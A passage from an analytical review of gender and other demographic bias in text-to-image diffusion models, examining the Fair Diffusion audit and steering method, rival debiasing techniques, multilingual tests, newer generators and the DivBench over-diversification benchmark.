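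This objection applies at least in part to the 56 percent figure. Seshadri's team selected training pictures by their captions, while Friedrich and colleagues selected them by how closely the pictures themselves resembled the prompt. Searching by picture probably avoids some of the mismatch, since a photograph of a club president at a dinner may not look much like "a photo of the face of a president". But it does not correct for gender words in the captions. A close-up of a woman in a mechanic's overalls can pass the threshold whether its caption reads "mechanic" or "female mechanic", so the training count still includes women whose pictures the model learned under a different label.

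The search could also err in the opposite direction. If CLIP associates engineering with men, it may score pictures of male engineers higher and retrieve too many of them. The training data would then look more male than it is, and the audit would underestimate amplification.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 finished its training on a smaller selection of attractive pictures. If the share of women in that selection differs from the share in the full collection, some of the apparent amplification would come from the choice of data.

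The journal version of Fair Diffusion doesn't make the obvious check, which would be to drop the retrieved pictures whose captions give a gender and count again. It cites Seshadri and colleagues only to support the point that automated searches are imprecise, and still presents amplification as a surprising finding. The 56 percent figure is good evidence that the generated pictures are more lopsided than the ones CLIP retrieves, but it only weakly supports the claim that the model amplifies the imbalance in its training data.

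The cause makes no difference to somebody who types "engineer" and gets nine men out of ten, but it matters more to developers. If captions are responsible, rewriting them to resemble real prompts might help, as Seshadri and colleagues suggest.

### The effect of the settings

Amplification also depends on how the user runs the model. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026) trained small models on data with a known bias, such as a set of faces in which nearly all the young people were women and nearly all the old people were men. They then kept the models fixed and changed only the settings for generating pictures. With a low guidance scale, the pictures were less biased than the training data, and with a high one they were more biased. This supports the suspicion that strong guidance makes groups more uniform, although the researchers did not test the guidance scale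 on occupations in Stable Diffusion.

Roos and colleagues varied the number of denoising steps in Stable Diffusion 2.1, using the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer". The share of men ranged from 94.9 to 98.7 percent and tended to rise with the number of steps. It was still rising after a score for picture quality had stopped improving. They suspect that the errors from taking few, large steps push some pictures away from the most typical result. They did not estimate the share of male lawyers in LAION-5B because of the caption problem that Seshadri's team had found, so their figures show that bias changes with the number of steps, but not whether the model amplifies the bias in its training data. The figures also suggest that the audit's 56 percent would change somewhat with different settings.

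The wording of the prompt can matter much more. Seshadri and colleagues found that "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly images of men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly images of women.

### Classifiers and binary labels

All these counts depend on FairFace, software that classifies whether a face looks male or female. With only these two labels, the audit can't detect whether non-binary people ever appear. Friedrich and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they allow 4 points either side of parity partly to account for gender being a spectrum. This makes the standard less strict, but the audit still doesn't count anyone outside the two labels.

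The classifier, FairFace, may also make mistakes, and the Fair Diffusion paper does not give its accuracy on the generated pictures. In the SEGA study, a different classifier had already failed on some attributes of generated faces, though Brack and colleagues don't report that gender was one of them.

Classifier mistakes could even make amplification appear where none exists. Suppose that women make up 10 percent of both the generated and the training pictures, and that the classifier gets 2 percent of the clean generated portraits wrong but 10 percent of the messier web photographs used for training. The measured share of women would be 11.6 percent in the generated pictures and 18 percent in the training pictures, a gap of 6.4 points, which is enough to count as amplification. These error rates are invented. An auditor would need to measure the real ones on both collections to rule this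 out.

Other researchers have similar difficulties. Seshadri and colleagues used CLIP to label gender, although CLIP is also part of the generator, and kept only pictures that CLIP labeled with at least 90 percent confidence. Some errors come from ambiguous occupation names. For example, "The face of a dishwasher" mostly retrieves and generates pictures of the front of a machine.

### Nine languages

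The lab later extended its audit beyond English. In *Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes*, Friedrich, Hämmerl and colleagues (2024) tested five generators on 3,630 prompts in nine languages, covering 150 occupations and 20 adjectives such as "ambitious". They generated 100 pictures per prompt, over 1.8 million in all. They again used FairFace, but this time compared its labels with human ratings.

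Their measure is the average distance from an even split, so an occupation with 90 percent men scores 0.4. They also calculated the score a generator would get by choosing the gender in each picture with a coin toss, which is about 0.04 with 100 pictures. This deals with the problem of chance that affected the earlier audit.

Every model was clearly biased in every language that it properly supported. The size of the bias varied between languages, but not according to their grammar. The pictures were skewed in German, Spanish and Arabic, which have masculine and feminine words for most occupations, and also in Korean and Chinese, which have no grammatical gender. With the same seed and settings, one model produced nearly identical pictures for the English "doctor" and the German "Doktor", except that the person's apparent gender changed. Some models scored close to what a coin toss would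 give in languages they had not been trained on, but mainly because they couldn't interpret the prompts and produced almost random pictures.

The researchers then tried prompts without gendered words. They replaced "accountant" with "a person who manages finances for others as a profession", which usually reduced the bias but left much of it. The longer prompts also produced fewer usable portraits. One model, MultiFusion, needed a median of 122 attempts to produce 100 visible faces, up from 109. In German they tried the gender star, a spelling such as "Jurist\*in" that combines the masculine and feminine words for lawyer. It often changed men into women but rarely the reverse, probably because the model splits the word into pieces and responds to the feminine ending.

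When the prompt used an explicitly feminine word, nearly all the pictures showed women. The models can therefore draw a female firefighter, but don't by default. In the same study, Friedrich and colleagues found that Fair Diffusion worked much better than neutral wording.

### Newer generators

The successors of Stable Diffusion 1.5 are not clearly more balanced. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) compared four versions on 20 occupations, half historically male and half historically female. It used five different prompts to generate 100 pictures for each occupation and version.

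| | SD 1.5 | SD 2.1 | SDXL | SD 3 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures showing men (%) | 77.0 | 77.3 | 81.0 | 70.1 |
| Average distance from an even split (points) | 28.9 | 31.5 | 32.5 | 29.1 |
| Average shortfall of women against the US workforce (points) | 27.1 | 27.6 | 31.2 | 20.4 |

Stable Diffusion 3 Medium shows more women than version 1.5 and comes closer to the American workforce, but its occupations are on average just as far from gender parity. It showed mostly women for seven of the ten historically female occupations, compared with two to four in the earlier versions, while its pilots became 98 percent male. Gupta and Brown use "amplification" for the gap between the pictures and the workforce, so their figures don't bear on the dispute over training data. They labeled gender with the classifier DeepFace. One of them checked 50 of its labels by hand and agreed with 48.

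They also tested OpenAI's GPT-image-1 on five of the most stereotyped occupations, but made only 20 pictures for each. Roughly two thirds of the pictures showed men, compared with 84.5 percent for the Stable Diffusion models. Large audits of commercial systems are expensive, and the multilingual team estimated that running its benchmark on DALL-E 3 and Imagen 3 would cost more than $30,000.

For *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) made 3,200 pictures with two newer commercial systems, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5, in the versions available in late January 2026. The prompts, such as "a person, photorealistic", did not mention occupations. Gemini produced mostly women and GPT mostly men, so a correction that always added women would make Gemini's output less balanced. Over 96 percent of the people in both systems' pictures appeared white, which an audit of gender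 alone would miss. Google and OpenAI keep their systems closed, so outsiders can count the people in the pictures but can't repeat the comparison with the training data.

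## Setting group proportions with Fair Diffusion, and the dispute over doing so

Fair Diffusion extends SEGA's control from one picture to many. It picks the steering direction at random for each picture, so the groups should appear in roughly the proportions someone has set.

### A lookup table and a random draw

The procedure starts with a lookup table of words that need correcting, with edit concepts and probabilities for each. Suppose the entry for "firefighter" contains "female person" and "male person", each with a probability of 0.5, and someone types "A photo of the face of a firefighter". The program finds "firefighter" in the table and, without changing the prompt, draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each picture. If the number is below 0.5, SEGA steers the picture towards "female person" and away from "male person". Otherwise, SEGA does the reverse.

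Friedrich and colleagues suggest that a company could build such a table into its service. In their experiments they steered every picture of every occupation, whether or not it needed correcting, so the results don't show how well a table can be used to identify prompts that need correcting.

The proportions also depend on how often the steering works. Let $p$ be the probability of steering towards "female person", and $s_f$ and $s_m$ the success rates for women and men. The share of women is then

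$$w = p\,s_f + (1-p)(1-s_m)$$

Suppose the success rates were 90 percent for women and 98 percent for men. With $p = 0.5$, women would appear in 45 + 1 = 46 percent of the pictures, at the lower edge of the fair boundary, which extends 4 points either side of parity. Raising $p$ to about 0.545 would restore an even split, but the operator would first have to measure the success rates for that occupation. No value of $p$ could raise the share of women above 90 percent.

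### Results for gender and age

Friedrich and colleagues generated another 250 pictures for each of the 150 occupations, using the same seeds as in the audit. They again split the occupations into those with more women and those with more men in the training data. In both groups, the median share of women moved inside the fair boundary. "Dishwasher" remained an outlier because its pictures showed the machine instead of a person, so there was no gender to edit.

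A group's median is weak evidence about any single occupation in it. In principle, nearly every occupation in a group could lie outside the boundary, half too low and half too high, and the median would still be inside. By the calculation used for the audit, chance alone would put about 28 of the 150 occupations outside, even if the steering worked like a perfect coin toss. The paper shows individual results for six occupations, all inside the boundary. Even with perfect steering, six occupations picked at random would all fall inside only about 30 percent of the time, so these six are probably not typical.

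Random draws are also uneven over short runs. With even odds, someone who asks for four pictures will get four people of the same gender one time in eight, even if the steering never fails. *FairGen* replaces the random draw with a running count for each cluster of similar prompts, and steers towards whichever group is underrepresented so far. This requires storing a numerical summary of what users ask for, which *FairGen* acknowledges could be a privacy problem.

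For age, the researchers used three groups: 0 to 19, 20 to 39, and 40 and over. They steered each picture towards one group, chosen with equal probability, and away from the other two. Stable Diffusion had shown mostly people aged 20 to 39, and Fair Diffusion brought all three groups within 4 percentage points of a third. This worked technically, but the list of occupations includes dentists, and few people would want a third of the dentists in the pictures to look under 20.

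Gender balance also improved on three other generators: Stable Diffusion 2.1, DeepFloyd-IF and Paella. For ethnicity and sexual orientation, the paper offers only example pictures. When the researchers steered "a photo of a happy couple" towards "homosexual", they often got two men, and they suggest "lesbian" as the concept for female couples.

The choice of edit concepts matters. The researchers tried four alternatives to steering towards one gender and away from the other:

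- steering towards "female person" or "male person" without steering away from anything
- steering towards one gender and away from "male person, female person" together
- steering towards "female gender" or "male gender" and away from "gender"
- steering towards one gender and away from "female person, male person, non-binary person"

All four reduced the bias, but none brought both medians inside the boundary. Naming the same gender on both sides makes the two directions interfere with each other. Stable Diffusion also seems to represent "gender" and "non-binary" poorly, and Friedrich and colleagues found that instructions for non-binary people gave fragile results. The method can therefore balance only groups that the generator can already depict.

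### Comparisons with later methods

Papers proposing rival methods report very different results for Fair Diffusion. In *Balancing Act*, Parihar, Bhat and colleagues (2024) object to fixing the group for each picture in advance, because forcing a half-finished face that already looks strongly female to become male can distort it. Their method generates pictures in a batch and pushes the whole batch towards the target mix, so that the pictures that are easiest to change are changed the most. On a generator of celebrity faces, this gave more even groups and better images than fixing the group for each picture. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the two approaches scored within half a point of each other, so the objection seems to matter less there.

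Their fairness score for two groups is $\sqrt{2}$ times the distance from an even split. The table converts this score into percentage points. Its last row comes from *Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Korada, Lolla and Biswas, 2025). Their method, SelfDebias, finds clusters of similar pictures and evens them out without anyone naming the groups.

| Distance from an even gender split (points) | General prompt | Doctor | Firefighter |
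|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 22.4 | 25.1 | 16.6 |
| ITI-GEN (learned additions to the prompt) | 3.5 | 5.1 | 13.0 |
| Fair Diffusion | 16.1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Balancing Act | 1.7 | 1.1 | 6.6 |
| SelfDebias | 0.6 | – | – |

Fair Diffusion was within the 4-point boundary for doctors and had the best result for firefighters, but did badly on the general prompt. This is odd, because SEGA changed the perceived gender of general faces every time in the SEGA study. Korada and colleagues copied the general-prompt figure from Parihar and colleagues, so the two papers report a single measurement.

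It is also unclear whether either figure applies to the real method. Parihar and colleagues write that Fair Diffusion adds terms to the prompt, and Korada and colleagues write that it changes the prompt's encoding, but it does neither. *FairGen* describes the guidance as a static direction, although SEGA recalculates it at every step. If the researchers implemented the method as they described it, they tested a different method.

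*FairGen* used a standard set of occupation prompts and longer prompts, such as one about a construction laborer laying bricks. Its gender bias scores, where lower is better, were as follows.

| Gender bias score | Stable Diffusion 2, long prompts | SDXL, long prompts | Occupation prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.734 | 0.730 | 0.798 |
| Changes to the prompt | 0.508 | 0.483 | 0.637 |
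| Fine-tuning | 0.339 | 0.302 | 0.392 |
| Fair Diffusion | 0.714 | 0.452 | 0.523 |
| FairGen | 0.231 | 0.267 | 0.160 |

Fair Diffusion reduced the score by only 3 percent on Stable Diffusion 2 with long prompts, compared with 34 percent on the occupation prompts. *FairGen* concludes that the method performs poorly on complex prompts. But Fair Diffusion reduced the score by 38 percent on SDXL with the same long prompts, so complexity can't be the whole explanation.

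The scores are inconsistent with the paper's own formula. According to the paper, they measure the gap between the actual and target shares, so with a target of 50 percent they can't exceed 0.5. In another test, the unmodified model scored 0.982 when the target was no men and 0.482 when it was only men. By the formula, its output would be both 98 percent and 52 percent male. The ranking of the methods may still be right, but the sizes of the differences are unreliable.

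Kim, Kim and Baik (2026), in *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization*, report the worst result for Fair Diffusion. On six occupations with Stable Diffusion 1.5, the gender imbalance score was 0.79 with Fair Diffusion and 0.73 without it. They class it as a method that changes the prompt and don't say how they ran it. The Balancing Act method, which came close to parity in its own paper, scored 0.41 in this test, so Fair Diffusion is not the only method that did worse when tested by researchers proposing a rival method.

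These comparisons don't confirm the lab's results for 150 occupations. Because the implementations are so uncertain, they don't refute them either.

### The computing cost

Friedrich and colleagues object to retraining because it takes a lot of computation. Li, Hu and colleagues (2023) make the same complaint about Fair Diffusion in *Fair Text-to-Image Diffusion via Fair Mapping*. They leave the generator unchanged and train a small network that adjusts the encoding of a prompt such as "doctor" until it is equally far from "male doctor" and "female doctor".

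Whether Fair Diffusion or fine-tuning takes less computing time depends on how many pictures people make. *FairGen* reports 12.3 hours to run its benchmark with the unmodified model and 13.1 hours with Fair Diffusion. Fine-tuning took 43.5 hours of training and then 12.5 hours per run. At those rates, fine-tuning would save time overall only after more than 70 runs. However, an overhead of 6.5 percent is surprisingly small for a method that doubles the number of network passes. If Fair Diffusion doubled the running time, fine-tuning would save time after four runs. The objection is therefore weak for someone making a few hundred pictures and much stronger for a large commercial service.

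Methods that avoid training can still be slow. Kim and colleagues' method also leaves the model's weights unchanged, but it takes 37.3 seconds per picture instead of 3.2.

### Who sets the proportions

Friedrich and colleagues infer from the failure to filter the bias out of GLIDE's training data that nobody can create a completely unbiased dataset. One failed attempt can't establish that. They make a stronger, practical argument that a probability is much easier to change than a dataset when people disagree about what is fair.

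Critics can reply that parity is only one idea of fairness, and that someone still has to choose the target proportions. A user could enter 70/30 instead of 50/50. However, the researchers report measurements only for equal shares, so their claim that the method can produce any proportion rests on how it works, not on tests of other targets. *FairGen* tested targets ranging from no men to only men and found that Fair Diffusion barely followed them, but this test used the same doubtful scores.

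The paper describes users as being in control, which is true for people who run the software themselves. But if a company fills in the lookup table behind its service, the company sets the proportions, and customers may never know the table exists. Publishing the table or letting customers edit it would partly solve this.

The same tool can make bias worse. An operator could set the probability of a female engineer to zero, and Friedrich and colleagues say that services need ways to detect malicious use. An individual gains little from this, because anyone can already type "male engineer". A hidden table of probabilities is more worrying, since it could affect every customer's pictures without appearing in any prompt.

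### Prompts that leave no choice

A more practical objection is that a random draw ignores context. Google had tried to make Gemini show a diverse range of people. In February 2024, it suspended Gemini's generation of images of people after the system produced racially diverse Wehrmacht soldiers and Vikings, as well as female popes. *Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025) uses the episode to introduce DivBench, the Darmstadt lab's test for both under-diversification, such as showing only male farmers, and over-diversification, such as showing female popes.

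DivBench has 60 entries. Twenty, such as "farmer" and "pirate", leave gender and race open. Another 20, such as "actress" and "pope", fix the gender, and the last 20, such as "samurai", fix the race. The researchers checked the fixed traits against sources such as Wikipedia and the database Wikidata, which lists only male kings of France. They generated 100 pictures per entry and used Llava, a model that answers questions about images, to label the people in them.

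Precision is the fraction of the groups a generator shows that are appropriate for the prompt, and recall is the fraction of the appropriate groups that it shows. If it shows both men and women as popes, its precision for gender is one half and its recall is 1. If it shows only male farmers, its precision is 1 and its recall is one half. Taken literally, these formulas ignore how often each group appears, so one woman among 100 farmers would give full recall. DivBench therefore can't replace an audit of proportions. It is also small, and some of its labels are questionable. For instance, it lists "olympic medal winner" among the entries with a fixed race.

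Most of the nine generators tested had high precision but low recall, meaning they rarely added the wrong groups but often left out groups that belonged. Adobe's Firefly had the highest recall and over-diversified the most.

The researchers then tried three corrections on Stable Diffusion 3.5. The simplest, a reduced form of Fair Diffusion, used no lookup table and steered every prompt towards a random gender and race. It increased variety but also changed traits that the prompt had specified.

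The other two first used the language model Llama 3 to determine which traits were open. Llama 3 repeatedly completed a sentence about the gender and descent of the person in the prompt, and the program took a majority vote. Using these answers to limit Fair Diffusion improved precision and recall. Writing the chosen traits into the prompt, without steering, gave the best scores for precision, recall and the two combined.

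A careful operator could have left "pope" out of the original lookup table, so the first result is partly due to the simplification. But nobody can list every such prompt in advance, and the language model in effect generates the table entry when needed.

### Rewriting the prompt instead

The success of prompt rewriting is at odds with the 2024 paper, in which Friedrich and colleagues had argued against it. They compared SEGA with two changes to the prompt on a handful of firefighter pictures. One inserted the word "female", and the other added that anyone can be a firefighter regardless of gender. Both sometimes failed to change the person's gender and altered the helmet, clothes or background. SEGA changed the gender each time and kept the composition.

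A few pictures of one occupation, made with an older generator, are weak evidence for a general preference. Keeping the composition matters only when there is an earlier picture to preserve, so it is a good reason to use SEGA for correcting a finished portrait. Someone who types a new prompt never sees the picture the generator would otherwise have made, so they lose nothing if rewriting the prompt changes the composition. Rewriting also works with closed services, whose customers can't use SEGA.

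Rewriting prompts still requires judgment about context. *FairImagen* (Fu, Brown and colleagues, 2025) includes a comparison method that uses prompts written by hand for each group. The paper cites Fair Diffusion as a source for this method, though the method involves no steering. It had the best gender fairness score, 0.732 on a scale where 1 means equal shares, compared with 0.167 for the unmodified model. But it also produced women for "a middle ages blacksmith", which Fu and colleagues count as a historical error. DivBench, by contrast, leaves the gender of "craftsman" open. Cases like these also arise when a language model is used to select which traits to vary, and whoever chooses and instructs that model influences how they are handled.
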